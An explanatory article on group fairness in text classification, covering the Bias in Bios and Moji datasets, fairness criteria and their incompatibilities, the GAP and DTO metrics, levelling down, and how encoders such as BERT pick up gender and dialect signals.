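# Group fairness in text classification and why encoders mix fair and unfair information

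## Text classifiers, sensitive groups and the data used to study them

Text classification assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters and systems that score comments for toxicity or match résumés to job advertisements. Group fairness concerns how such a system treats groups of people, such as women and men or speakers of different dialects. A classifier is unfair in this sense when its predictions or errors differ systematically between groups. The characteristic that defines the groups is called the sensitive attribute (A in formulas).

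Most modern classifiers work on a vector, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text. This vector carries information about people's gender or dialect along with the information the task requires. Much of the research on fair text classification tries to separate the two.

### From a biography to a prediction

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, studied classifiers that predict people's occupations from short online biographies. Their running example is a hypothetical nurse called Nancy Lee. The researchers removed the first sentence of her biography because it gives her profession. The classifier has to predict the task label Y, "nurse", from the remaining text, which includes her graduation with honours from Lehigh University in 1998 and her experience in "weight loss surgery, patient support, education, and diabetes".

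A text classifier first applies an encoder, a learned function that turns the text x into a vector Z = Enc(x), called the representation. Many of these studies use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In its base version, Z has 768 entries. The entries have no individual labels such as "works in a hospital", and each depends on the whole text.

A classification layer then computes one score per occupation, s = WZ + b, where W is a table of learned weights with a row for each occupation and b is a list of constants. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, so that occupation k receives exp(s_k) divided by the sum of exp(s_j) over all occupations j. The prediction Ŷ is the occupation with the highest probability. The classification layer receives only Z, not the biography, so any information it uses about Nancy Lee, whether her work with patients or her gender,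 must be in Z.

In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) kept BERT's weights fixed, trained a small network on top of it, and examined that network's last hidden vector as the representation. Practitioners now also classify texts by prompting large language models, or take vectors from those models, as Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025) note in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*. Taking vectors from a larger model changes only the encoder in the pipeline.

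### What an unequal error costs

The simplest occupation classifier that De-Arteaga and colleagues trained recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female ones. A recruiter who used it to look for surgeons would not see those it missed. Commercial products do related work. Workday, which says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, offers a feature that compares a résumé with a job posting. Job applicants are suing the company, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday replied in filings of November 2026 that it only supplies software and made none of the decisions at issue, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

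One serious error in content moderation is flagging a harmless message. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of tweets that people had labelled for hate speech or abuse. With all five collections, the classifiers called tweets in African American English (AAE) abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English (SAE). Changing the threshold at which a system flags a message does not remove this disparity. *How AI Fails* (2025) shows that a toxicity model's false positive rate, the share of benign posts it flags, is higher for AAE posts at all but the most extreme thresholds.

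Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) point out in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that a less sensitive filter would flag fewer harmless AAE posts but would also miss more of the abuse aimed at AAE speakers.

### Three ways a group enters a text

A text can reveal that its author belongs to a sensitive group even if it never mentions the group. The tweet "Naw im cool" contains no reference to race, but "Naw" is a clue to dialect, and the classifiers in Elazar and Goldberg (2018), *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, consistently recovered the tweet's African American English (AAE) label. Dialect can also cause errors before a text is scored for sentiment or toxicity. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, ran a popular language identification tool on tweets by users whose language aligned with African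 American or white neighbourhoods. The tool classified 13.2% of the African American-aligned tweets as non-English, compared with 7.6% of the white-aligned ones, and almost all of the rejected tweets the researchers checked were English. Discarding tweets classified as non-English before measuring public opinion therefore removes a larger share of AAE speakers' opinions.

The text may instead describe a member of the group, as Nancy Lee's biography does. In such text, the clues are pronouns, first names and the facts the writer chose to include.

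The text may also merely mention the group. A sentence about Black people need not come from a Black author or describe any particular person, but words for groups are frequent in abusive training examples, and a classifier can learn to treat those words as signs of abuse. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested hate speech classifiers built on large language models. One of them wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its thirteen errors on statements about Black people involved slurs that members of the group have reclaimed for use among themselves, which the benchmark tests only for some groups. When the wording was the same for every group, the differences in false positives shrank towards zero, so a good part of the raw gap came from the choice of test sentences. Reclaimed slurs also show that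 mention and authorship can be hard to separate, because whether such a word is an insult depends largely on who uses it.

Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, drew a similar distinction for gender, between the person a text is about, the person it addresses and the person speaking. They found that the clues to each differ. A classifier they trained to recognise the speaker's gender was right 78% of the time on that task, but only 47% of the time on the gender of the person being discussed. So a method that removes one kind of clue may leave another in place. Deleting names and pronouns, for example, helps somewhat with a biography but hardly at all with a tweet written in dialect.

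### Fair and unfair information

Fair information is signal in the representation that a classifier can use without violating the chosen fairness criterion, and unfair information is signal whose use violates it. In Nancy Lee's biography, "patient support" is fair information because it describes her work and would be equally good evidence in a man's biography. The word "she" is unfair information. It doesn't describe her work, and it helps a classifier guess "nurse" only because most of the nurses in the training data are women.

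Many words are evidence of both occupation and gender. In a physician's biography, "women's health" names a field of medicine, which helps a classifier distinguish the physician from an attorney. It also contains "women", which De-Arteaga and colleagues found to be among the strongest clues to gender after they deleted first names and pronouns. Dinan and colleagues counted words in Wikipedia biographies and found that "modelling" and "cooking" were over-represented in those of women, and "finance" and "presiding" in those of men. All four words are also evidence about a career. Removing every such word would destroy much of the information needed to classify occupations, but keeping them all lets the classifier infer gender even without pronouns. Whether that inference is objectionable depends on the fairness criterion, so it can't be decided from a list of words alone.

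### Bias in Bios

Two datasets dominate the experiments, and *KINDER* (2026), a paper on fair representations, still uses both. The first is Bias in Bios, or Bios, a collection of biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues built.

Bias in Bios built its dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It searched sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 for English lines that begin with two capitalised words, as a name would, followed by "is a" and a job title from the US government's classification of occupations. It kept the 28 most frequent occupations, merged a few (an economics professor counts as a professor) and removed duplicates, which left 397,340 biographies with a median length of 72 tokens (roughly, words). The paper used 65% of them for training, 10% for tuning (the development set) and 25% for the final test, with the same mix of occupations in each part.

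Later copies differ slightly because some of the web pages have disappeared. *Null It Out* (2020), which introduced a popular method for removing group information, used 393,423 biographies. Shen and colleagues used about 257,000 for training, 40,000 for development and 99,000 for testing, which are the sizes most readers will encounter.

The occupations differ widely in size and gender balance. Three in ten training texts are about professors, while fewer than a thousand are about rappers. Within occupations, the split between women and men ranges from nearly even to more than nine to one. The counts below, for eleven of the 28 occupations, come from *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022).

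| Occupation | Training biographies | Share of women |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 2,567 | 92.9% |
| Nurse | 12,316 | 90.8% |
| Model | 4,867 | 82.7% |
| Teacher | 10,531 | 60.2% |
| Journalist | 12,960 | 49.5% |
| Physician | 26,648 | 49.4% |
| Professor | 76,748 | 45.1% |
| Attorney | 21,169 | 38.3% |
| Software engineer | 4,492 | 15.8% |
| Surgeon | 8,829 | 14.8% |
| Rapper | 911 | 9.7% |

Women account for 46% of the training texts overall, but the dataset is less balanced within individual occupations. Small groups also make measurements less precise. The training set has only 88 biographies of female rappers, and if the test set has the same proportions, it contains about 34. One biography would then change the measured success rate for that group by about three percentage points.

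Neither label was collected by asking people. The occupation label is the title in the deleted first sentence. The search pattern captures only one title, so a surgeon who is also a professor may be labeled as either. Some labels also overlap in meaning. Predicting "physician" for someone labeled "surgeon" counts as an error, though a human reader might accept it.

The gender label comes from the pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the subjects probably chose these themselves, because people usually write such biographies about themselves in the third person, but the researchers could not confirm who wrote any given text. The label has only two values, so it leaves out everyone who is neither a "he" nor a "she", a simplification the researchers say erases people. The data also covers only people with a biography on the web, who are not representative of the workforce.

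### Moji

The second dataset, usually called Moji, consists of tweets. Its task label is sentiment (happy or sad), and its sensitive attribute is dialect (African American English or Standard American English).

The dialect label comes from Blodgett and colleagues, who started with public tweets sent in the United States in 2013 with location data. After filtering, they had 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users. For each tweet, they looked up the racial composition of the census block group it came from, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 people, and averaged these figures for each user. They then used a statistical model to learn which words go with which neighbourhoods. The model treats each message as a mixture of four vocabularies, one for each of four demographic categories. It starts from the average composition of the user's neighbourhoods and adjusts the mixture to fit the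 words in the message. A tweet from a mostly Black area can therefore count as not AAE if its vocabulary does not fit.

Linguistic checks support the result. Of 31 spellings that earlier studies had linked to AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as probable in the African American vocabulary as in the others, and "iont" (for "I don't") was about 930 times as probable. The habitual "be" construction, as in "I be tripping", appeared about twelve times as often in the African American-aligned tweets as in the white-aligned ones.

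The label is a fair guide to dialect but a less reliable one to race or ethnicity. Blodgett and colleagues stress that some African Americans do not speak AAE and that some AAE speakers are not African American, and they treat the census figures as a rough proxy. Later work has been looser in describing the label. *fairlib* (2022), a software library for fairness experiments, calls it "race", in quotation marks, and adds that it is based on language use. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, more accurately lists the attribute as dialect, "related to race".

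Elazar and Goldberg also kept only tweets for which the model's confidence was above 80%. They note that this makes the data an extreme case, in which the language strongly predicts the attribute. Moji is therefore a poor guide to how easily a classifier could detect the group in more ordinary prose.

They also added the sentiment label. They made separate lists of positive and negative emoji, collected tweets with symbols from only one list, labeled each tweet according to its symbol, and then deleted the symbol from the text. This method labels many tweets with little effort, but the labels are noisy. A classifier they trained on a balanced version reached 67.4% accuracy, and its errors included many tweets with ambiguous sentiment. For example, "I can't take Amanda seriously" was labeled positive, presumably because its author was joking. Some of any method's error on Moji comes from such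 tweets, and changing how the method handles dialect will not remove it.

The usual version has 100,000 training tweets, with 8,000 each for development and testing. Half of the training tweets are happy and half are in AAE, but the combinations are deliberately unequal: 40% are happy and AAE, 10% happy and SAE, 10% sad and AAE, and 40% sad and SAE. Each combination makes up a quarter of the test set. A rule that labeled every AAE tweet happy and every SAE tweet sad would be right on 80% of the training tweets and 50% of the test tweets. *KINDER* uses a more skewed variant, in which the same rule would be right on 90% of the training tweets.

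Elazar and Goldberg justified the artificial skew with the example of a collection of CVs that has as many managers as non-managers but few women among the managers. *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders* (2022) adds that a system may be trained on public or volunteered data that do not resemble the texts it later classifies.

Bios has no such mismatch. Women are 14.8% of the surgeons in its training set and 14.6% in its test set, so a classifier can gain test accuracy by using gender as a clue to occupation. The same method for hiding the group can therefore appear to improve a classifier on Moji, where relying on dialect lowers test accuracy, and to damage it on Bios.

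## What the group fairness criteria require

Group fairness criteria compare rates between groups, but differ in whom they compare. Demographic parity compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other. Equal opportunity and equalised odds compare only people who share a true label, and calibration compares people who received the same score. In the formulas below, the task label Y is 1 or 0 (a surgeon or not, an abusive post or a harmless one), and the sensitive attribute A is 0 for one group and 1 for the other.

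### Four criteria

Demographic parity holds when the classifier predicts the label equally often in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Demographic parity requires a résumé screener that classifies 30% of the men as surgeons to classify 30% of the women as surgeons too. The criterion does not use the true label, so an auditor can check it without knowing who is a surgeon, and label errors do not affect the result. This is an advantage in abuse detection, where the label is only an annotator's opinion and the annotator may have misread a dialect.

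Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two objections to demographic parity. The first is that a screener could satisfy it while choosing well-qualified men and unqualified women, as long as the same percentage of each group was chosen. They note that this can happen without ill intent when there is little training data on one group. The second is that the criterion rules out a perfect classifier whenever the groups' base rates differ.

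Their alternative, equalised odds, compares people with the same true label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires groups to have equal true positive rates (when y = 1) and equal false positive rates (when y = 0). The rate of positive predictions may still differ between groups, but by no more than the rate of positive labels does. A perfect classifier always meets this criterion, but working well only for the majority group is not enough.

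Equal opportunity keeps only the y = 1 half of the equalized odds condition. In Hardt and colleagues' lending example, people who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one in each group, but there is no requirement for those who would default. This suits a search for surgeons, where the harm falls on the surgeons a recruiter never sees. It suits content moderation less well. If Y = 1 means "abusive", equal opportunity requires only that a filter catch the same share of abusive posts in AAE and SAE, so the filter could satisfy it while flagging harmless posts far more often in AAE.

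Both criteria depend on the labels being correct. Hardt and colleagues also call them oblivious, because they depend only on the joint distribution of Y, A and Ŷ. An outsider can therefore test a commercial system without seeing how it works. However, an oblivious test cannot distinguish two situations with the same joint distribution, even when most people would judge one fair and the other unfair.

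Calibration within groups concerns the score R that a classifier gives before anyone applies a threshold:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and both groups

Calibration requires that 80% of the posts with a toxicity score of 0.8 be abusive, whether they are in AAE or SAE. A moderator can then interpret the score the same way for everyone. Predictive value parity, which *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) describes as a weaker version of calibration, requires only that positive predictions be right equally often in each group, and that the same hold for negative predictions. Calibration alone guarantees little, because a system that gave every AAE post the same score, equal to the share of AAE posts that are abusive, would be calibrated for that group but useless for moderating those posts.

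All these criteria concern averages over groups. Individual fairness instead requires similar people to receive similar predictions, so it needs a measure of similarity, which is hard to agree on. Counterfactual fairness requires the prediction for a particular text to stay the same if the text is changed to refer to a different group.

The choice of criterion also determines which information in a representation is unfair. Suppose that "patient support" is more common in women's biographies only because more women are nurses. Under demographic parity, the phrase is unfair information because a classifier that relies on it will predict "nurse" more often for women. Equalised odds treats the phrase as fair information, provided that it is equally common in the biographies of male and female nurses, and equally common in those of men and women in other jobs.

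### A worked example

Suppose a recruiter searches 1,000 biographies of men and 1,000 of women for surgeons, and 400 of the men and 200 of the women are surgeons. The base rates are π0 = 0.40 and π1 = 0.20. A perfect classifier picks exactly these surgeons, so its demographic parity gap, the difference between the shares of men and women it picks, is 0.20. Its true positive rate is 1.00 in both groups, so the gap in true positive rates is 0.

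Now suppose the classifier must pick 300 people from each group. It has to leave out at least 100 male surgeons and include at least 100 women who are not surgeons, because only 200 of the women are. In the best case, where it makes only these errors, the true positive rate is 0.75 for men and 1.00 for women, so enforcing demographic parity has created a gap in equal opportunity where none existed.

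The recruiter could also equalise the numbers at a different level. The table shows the fewest possible errors for three choices.

| Picked from each group | Errors, men | Errors, women | True positive rate, men | True positive rate, women | False positive rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 300 | 100 | 100 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.125 |
| 400 | 0 | 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

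The total is 200 errors in every row. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that no method can make fewer.

Let e0 and e1 be the error rates in the two groups. Every error is either a false positive, which raises the share of positive predictions above the base rate, or a false negative, which lowers it. The share of positive predictions in a group can therefore differ from its base rate by at most the error rate:

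|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − πa| ≤ ea

Under demographic parity, both groups have the same share of positive predictions, p. Adding the two inequalities gives

e0 + e1 ≥ |π0 − p| + |p − π1| ≥ |π0 − π1|

The last step uses the triangle inequality, since the distance from π0 to π1 through p is at least the direct distance. In the example, 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.40 − 0.20, so the classifier that picks 300 from each group meets the bound exactly.

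So at least one group's error rate is half the difference in base rates or more. The bound does not determine how the errors are split between the groups. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) points out that one group may have all the errors, as in the first and last rows of the table. Overall accuracy can conceal this. With 9,000 men and 1,000 women, and the same base rates as before, a classifier could pick 40% of each group and classify 98% of the 10,000 biographies correctly while misclassifying one woman in five.

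The two standard datasets, Bias in Bios and Moji, differ sharply in how much error demographic parity requires. In the training set of Bias in Bios, roughly 9.5% of the women are nurses but only 0.8% of the men. If a nurse classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates for women and men must therefore add up to at least about 8.7 percentage points, the difference between these base rates. In Moji's skewed training set, the base rates differ by 60 points, so the two error rates must add up to at least 60 points. In its balanced test set, the base rates are equal, so demographic parity need not reduce accuracy.

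### Which criteria cannot hold together

When base rates differ, demographic parity is incompatible with equalised odds for any classifier that is of some use. The share of positive predictions in group a is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = TPR × πa + FPR × (1 − πa)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If both rates are the same in the two groups, the shares differ by (TPR − FPR) × (π0 − π1). With unequal base rates, that product is zero only if TPR equals FPR, which means the classifier is as likely to pick someone who is not a surgeon as someone who is. Equal opportunity alone can coexist with demographic parity. Both hold in the last row of the table, at the price of wrongly picking a quarter of the women who are not surgeons and none of the men.

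Equalised odds also conflicts with predictive value parity. Suppose the classifier finds 80% of the surgeons in each group and wrongly picks 10% of everyone else. Among the men, it picks 320 surgeons and 60 others, so 84% of its picks are right. Among the women, it picks 160 surgeons and 80 others, so only 67% are right. The percentage is lower for women because their group contains fewer surgeons and more people who could be mistaken for them. Alexandra Chouldechova proved, in a result Zhao and Gordon cite, that an imperfect classifier that gives yes-or-no predictions cannot satisfy both criteria when base rates differ. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found the same conflict between equalised odds and calibrated scores.

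Calibration conflicts with demographic parity when groups have different base rates. If scores are calibrated within a group, their average equals the group's base rate. Groups with different base rates must then have different average scores, so the scores cannot have the same distribution across groups.

If a classifier is perfect, the only criteria that can conflict are demographic parity and the others. Real classifiers make errors, so their developers have to choose among the criteria. Researchers working with Bias in Bios and Moji have mostly chosen equal opportunity.

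### GAP: one number for many labels

None of the 28 occupations in Bias in Bios is the obvious "positive" label. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, apply equal opportunity to each label in turn: male and female surgeons must have equal true positive rates, as must male and female teachers, and so on. Like earlier work on the dataset, they combine the differences into a root mean square:

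GAP = √[ (1/C) × Σ (TPR of group 0 for label y − TPR of group 1 for label y)² ]

The sum runs over all C labels. Here is an invented example with three occupations.

| Occupation | True positive rate, men | True positive rate, women | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Teacher | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.0009 |
| Surgeon | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.0576 |

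The squares average 0.0196, whose square root is 0.14. A second classifier with a difference of 0.14 in every occupation would have the same GAP, although it would treat female surgeons much better and everyone else worse. Squaring also removes the sign, so the GAP does not show that women do better than men among the teachers.

A large difference on one label is easier to miss when there are more labels. If surgeon were the only one of 28 occupations with any difference, the same difference of 0.24 would give a GAP of 0.045. Even a classifier that recognised every male surgeon and no female surgeons would have a GAP of only 0.19 if it recognised men and women equally often in each of the other 27 occupations.

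Each occupation has the same weight, however few people are in it. The test set has so few female rappers that chance alone could easily shift their true positive rate by eight percentage points. The formula squares the differences, so chance differences in opposite directions do not cancel out, and small groups tend to raise the GAP.

*Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) shows how much the averaging method affects the score. A plain mean of the three differences above would be 0.10, and the maximum is 0.24. The root mean square lies between them because it gives more weight to large differences. The paper recommends that researchers state and justify their choice of method. It also suggests publishing a confusion matrix for each group, which counts how often the classifier gave each prediction for each true label. Readers can calculate nearly any measure from these tables, which would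 contain about 3,000 numbers for 28 occupations and four groups.

The gap between two groups' rates can be measured as a difference or a ratio. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, give the example of false positive rates of 0.02 and 0.01. The difference of 0.01 looks negligible, yet one group gets false alarms at twice the rate of the other. When they asked five teams why they had used differences or ratios, all five had used differences because earlier papers had. Yeh and colleagues recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences. But a ratio, unlike a difference, depends on whether one compares successes or errors. If a classifier finds 98% of one group's surgeons and 99% of another's, the difference is 0.01 whether one compares the surgeons found or the surgeons missed, but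 the ratio is close to 1 for those found and 2 for those missed.

### The fairness score and DTO

Many papers turn the GAP into a fairness score, 100 × (1 − GAP), so that higher is better and 100 means no gap for any label. The three-occupation example scores 86. In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen and colleagues report 85.1 for a classifier trained on Bias in Bios without any fairness method, and 61.2 for one trained the same way on Moji.

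Methods that raise this score often lower accuracy, and researchers want a single number for the trade-off. Distance to optimum (DTO), which *Balancing out Bias* (2021) already used for this purpose, treats accuracy and fairness as the two coordinates of a point and measures the straight line to an ideal point:

DTO = √[ (ideal accuracy − accuracy)² + (ideal fairness − fairness)² ]

A classifier's DTO depends on where the ideal point is. Shen and colleagues place it at 100% accuracy and a fairness score of 100. Their plainly trained Moji classifier has an accuracy of 72.3% and a fairness score of 61.2, so its DTO is √(27.7² + 38.8²) = 47.7. Leteno and colleagues reprint the same scores but give a DTO of √(7.2² + 30.2²) = 31.0, because their ideal point combines the best accuracy and the best fairness score that any method in their comparison achieved, 79.5 and 91.4.

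If the ideal point depends on which methods are compared, it moves whenever someone adds or removes one. For example, Leteno and colleagues' method has the same accuracy (75.2%) and fairness score (91.4) on Moji in three of their tables, but its DTO (distance to the optimum) is 4.29, 1.00 and 1.17.

Moving the ideal point can reverse the ranking of two methods. In the paper's results for Bias in Bios, one method has 83.7% accuracy and a fairness score of 86.4, and another has 81.7% and 88.4. The fairer method is better when measured from the paper's ideal point, with a DTO of 3.1 against 4.4, but the more accurate method is better when measured from 100 and 100, with a DTO of 21.2 against 21.7. Readers comparing papers should therefore recalculate DTO from the accuracy and fairness scores, using the same ideal point for all of them.

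Even with a fixed ideal point, DTO treats a point of accuracy and a point of fairness as equally valuable, which few applications would justify. It also describes one trained model, but most methods have a setting that trades accuracy for fairness, and someone has to choose its value. Han and colleagues compared four methods on Bias in Bios under seven rules for choosing the value, such as highest accuracy or highest fairness within an accuracy limit. Each method had the best DTO under at least one rule. A claim that one method beats another therefore means little unless the paper explains how it selected the models.

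### Levelling down

In Bias in Bios, the classifier correctly identifies 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons. A developer could close this gap by making the classifier identify more of the women or fewer of the men. Lowering the men's rate to 54.5% would close the gap without making any woman better off.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to "levelling down", in which the better-served group loses and no one else gains. In a trade-off, one group's loss makes another's gain possible. For example, if a recruiter has a fixed number of interviews to give, inviting more women means inviting fewer men. The number of surgeons a classifier can recognise is not fixed in this way.

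In the extreme case, a classifier that always gives the same answer satisfies equalised odds, as Hardt and colleagues observe, because it treats everybody identically. Han and colleagues got a similar result on Bias in Bios. When they chose the setting with the highest fairness, one method that erases group information reached a perfect fairness score of 100 with an accuracy of 29.8%, about the same as labelling every biography "professor". Selecting by DTO can also produce such a model. In one series of Moji experiments, Leteno and colleagues used DTO to select a model and obtained a fairness score of 99.5 with 50.4% accuracy, hardly better than random guessing. They explain that an untrained classifier is very fair because it performs equally badly for everyone.

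Milder cases are harder to spot. Han and colleagues compared two versions of one classifier, saved at different stages of training. For paralegals, one version had smaller gaps between groups but recognised substantially fewer people in every group. Such a loss may barely change overall accuracy, so it is visible only in the separate rates for each group. Male surgeons make up about 3% of the biographies, so lowering their true positive rate from 71% to 54.5% would improve the GAP but reduce overall accuracy by only half a percentage point.

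Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. With a minimum of 70%, the surgeon classifier would have to find many more of the women who are surgeons, and finding fewer of the men would not help it meet the requirement. However, a classifier can usually find more surgeons only by also picking more people who are not surgeons. Someone also has to choose the minimum.

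### What practitioners choose

In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023) asked 24 machine learning practitioners to choose a toxicity filter for an imaginary social media platform from three versions of BERT. Model A was trained in the ordinary way, model B for individual fairness, and model C for group fairness.

The participants chose four times. They first saw accuracy figures for the whole dataset, then the same figures for comments that mention particular groups. Next, they saw four sentences in which the researchers had swapped identity words, such as "gay" for "white", to show whether each model's classification changed. Finally, they ran ten tests and could use their own examples.

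| After seeing | Model A (ordinary) | Model B (individual fairness) | Model C (group fairness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Accuracy by group | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Sentences with swapped words | 7 | 16 | 1 |
| Their own tests | 9 | 11 | 4 |

Each view favoured the model whose training matched it. Yet B and C were almost the same by the researchers' measurements. Both had a balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on toxic and on harmless comments, of 88.3%. Balanced accuracy on comments about minority groups differed from the overall figure by 4.5 percentage points for B, 4.6 for C and 6.0 for A. Replacing an identity word left the classification unchanged for 74% of comments with B, 72% with C and 50% with A. The large swings between B and C therefore came more from the presentation than from the models.

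The study is small, and because everyone saw the views in the same order, it cannot separate the effect of a view from the effect of seeing it later. The participants' reasons are still informative. Many who stayed with A wanted to catch as much abuse as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. Those who preferred C after the group view often wanted to protect harmless comments about minorities. They disagreed about which error matters more, and none of the fairness formulas can settle that. Participants also disagreed about whether swapping an identity word should leave the verdict unchanged, and some chose A because its verdicts did change.

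### What the law says about these measures

The closest legal counterpart to these formulas is disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. One numerical version is the 80% rule, which Ashktorab and colleagues attribute to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines. As Hardt and colleagues describe it, a practice has disparate impact if the disadvantaged group's selection rate is no more than 80% of the other group's.

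This is a looser, one-sided version of demographic parity that uses a ratio instead of a difference. It does not consider who is qualified. The perfect surgeon classifier in the worked example picks 20% of the women and 40% of the men, a ratio of 0.5, so it fails the rule even though it makes no errors. A classifier could also pass the rule while picking unqualified women.

As legal background for such measures, Leteno and colleagues cite Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination in employment; Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means; and Recital 27 of the EU's AI Act, which lists non-discrimination and fairness among general ethical principles. None of these provisions contains a fairness formula or sets a maximum GAP, and a GAP of zero does not establish that a system complies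 with them. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that a developer who reaches equal rates by levelling down fails the substantive aims of equality law, because the people the law is meant to help gain nothing.

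## How an encoder comes to mix group signal with task signal

During pretraining, an encoder such as BERT learns from a large collection of general text that has no task labels. A developer then either fine-tunes the encoder on labelled examples or keeps its weights fixed and trains only a classifier on top. Pretraining puts information about groups into the vector, and training on skewed examples then teaches the classifier to rely on that information.

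### What pretraining stores

During pretraining, BERT learns to predict hidden words in a passage from the remaining words. This task doesn't distinguish a word's meaning from the stereotypes associated with it. A network can better fill the blank in "the nurse said ___ would be back soon" if it has learned that most nurses in its training text are women. The same association helps it fill the blank in "she works as a ___". Because gender and occupation help predict each other, their representations in the vector overlap, and a change that moves a vector towards "nurse" also tends to move it towards "female".

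Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, followed this process in a Dutch BERT they trained from scratch. They saved copies of the model throughout training, collected its vectors for clearly female and clearly male words, and looked for a flat boundary between the two sets. A clear boundary appeared around epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training text), and the gender information was spread over many entries of the vector. They then put job titles into short sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber") and checked which side of the boundary the title's vector fell on.

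Titles fell on the correct side far more often when the sentence matched the stereotype. Generic titles tended to stay on the male side even when the sentence was about a woman, so the association from pretraining often had more influence than a pronoun two words away. Dutch makes this a hard test, because many of its job titles are historically male forms now used for everyone, and "zij" can mean "they" as well as "she". Still, the experiment shows that a job title's vector can carry gender information before anyone trains an occupation classifier.

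### What skewed training data add

A classifier's training loss falls whenever it gives the correct label a higher probability, and in a skewed dataset, using gender can raise that probability. Among the nurses and surgeons in the Bias in Bios training set, about 90% of the women are nurses, compared with about 13% of the men. A classifier could therefore distinguish the two occupations well from the pronoun alone.

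Real biographies contain more than a pronoun. Gender adds almost nothing to the prediction if the text mentions "ten years of performing heart transplants", but it may decide the prediction if the text mentions only a hospital and a university. The resulting errors mainly affect people whose gender is unusual for their occupation and whose biographies are uninformative, such as female surgeons and male nurses.

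### Gaps that follow the gender balance of an occupation

De-Arteaga and colleagues found this pattern with three kinds of classifier, all simpler than BERT. One used a list of the words in the biography, and another used the average of pretrained word vectors. The third was a recurrent neural network with attention, which processed the words in order and gave each a weight. For every occupation, the researchers subtracted the men's true positive rate from the women's and compared this difference with the share of women in the occupation.

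The gender gap in true positive rate was strongly correlated with the share of women in an occupation, at 0.82 or more for each classifier. Women tended to have the lower true positive rate in occupations with few women, and men in occupations with few men. The gap between male and female surgeons is one example.

Such gaps make an existing imbalance larger. Women are 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but only 11.6% of those the word-list classifier correctly identifies. De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated ten rounds of selection with the recurrent network, in which the people it classified correctly in one round became the candidates for the next. The underrepresented gender's share shrank further over the rounds. The simulation assumes that nobody new enters the pool, so it shows how an imbalance can grow but does not forecast any labour market.

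To isolate the effect of explicit clues, the researchers removed first names from the test biographies and swapped the pronouns and titles, so that "she" became "he" and "Mr" became "Ms". Between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the classifier. The changes often followed stereotypes. The word-list classifier labelled some women's occupations correctly only after the swap. Before the swap, it had labelled 14.7% of the rappers in this group as models, 4.8% of the surgeons as professors and 3.8% of the surgeons as physicians.

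### What remains without names and pronouns

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether deleting explicit gender clues before training would help. They removed each subject's first name and eleven words, including "she", "his", "himself" and "Mrs", and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy stayed roughly the same and the gaps between women and men shrank, but some occupations kept very large gaps, and the gaps still correlated with the occupations' gender balance.

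| Classifier's input | Correlation of gap with share of women, full text | Same, names and pronouns deleted | Predictions changed by swapping clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of words | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

The correlations measure how closely the gaps follow the gender balance, not how large the gaps are, so a correlation can stay high even if every gap halves.

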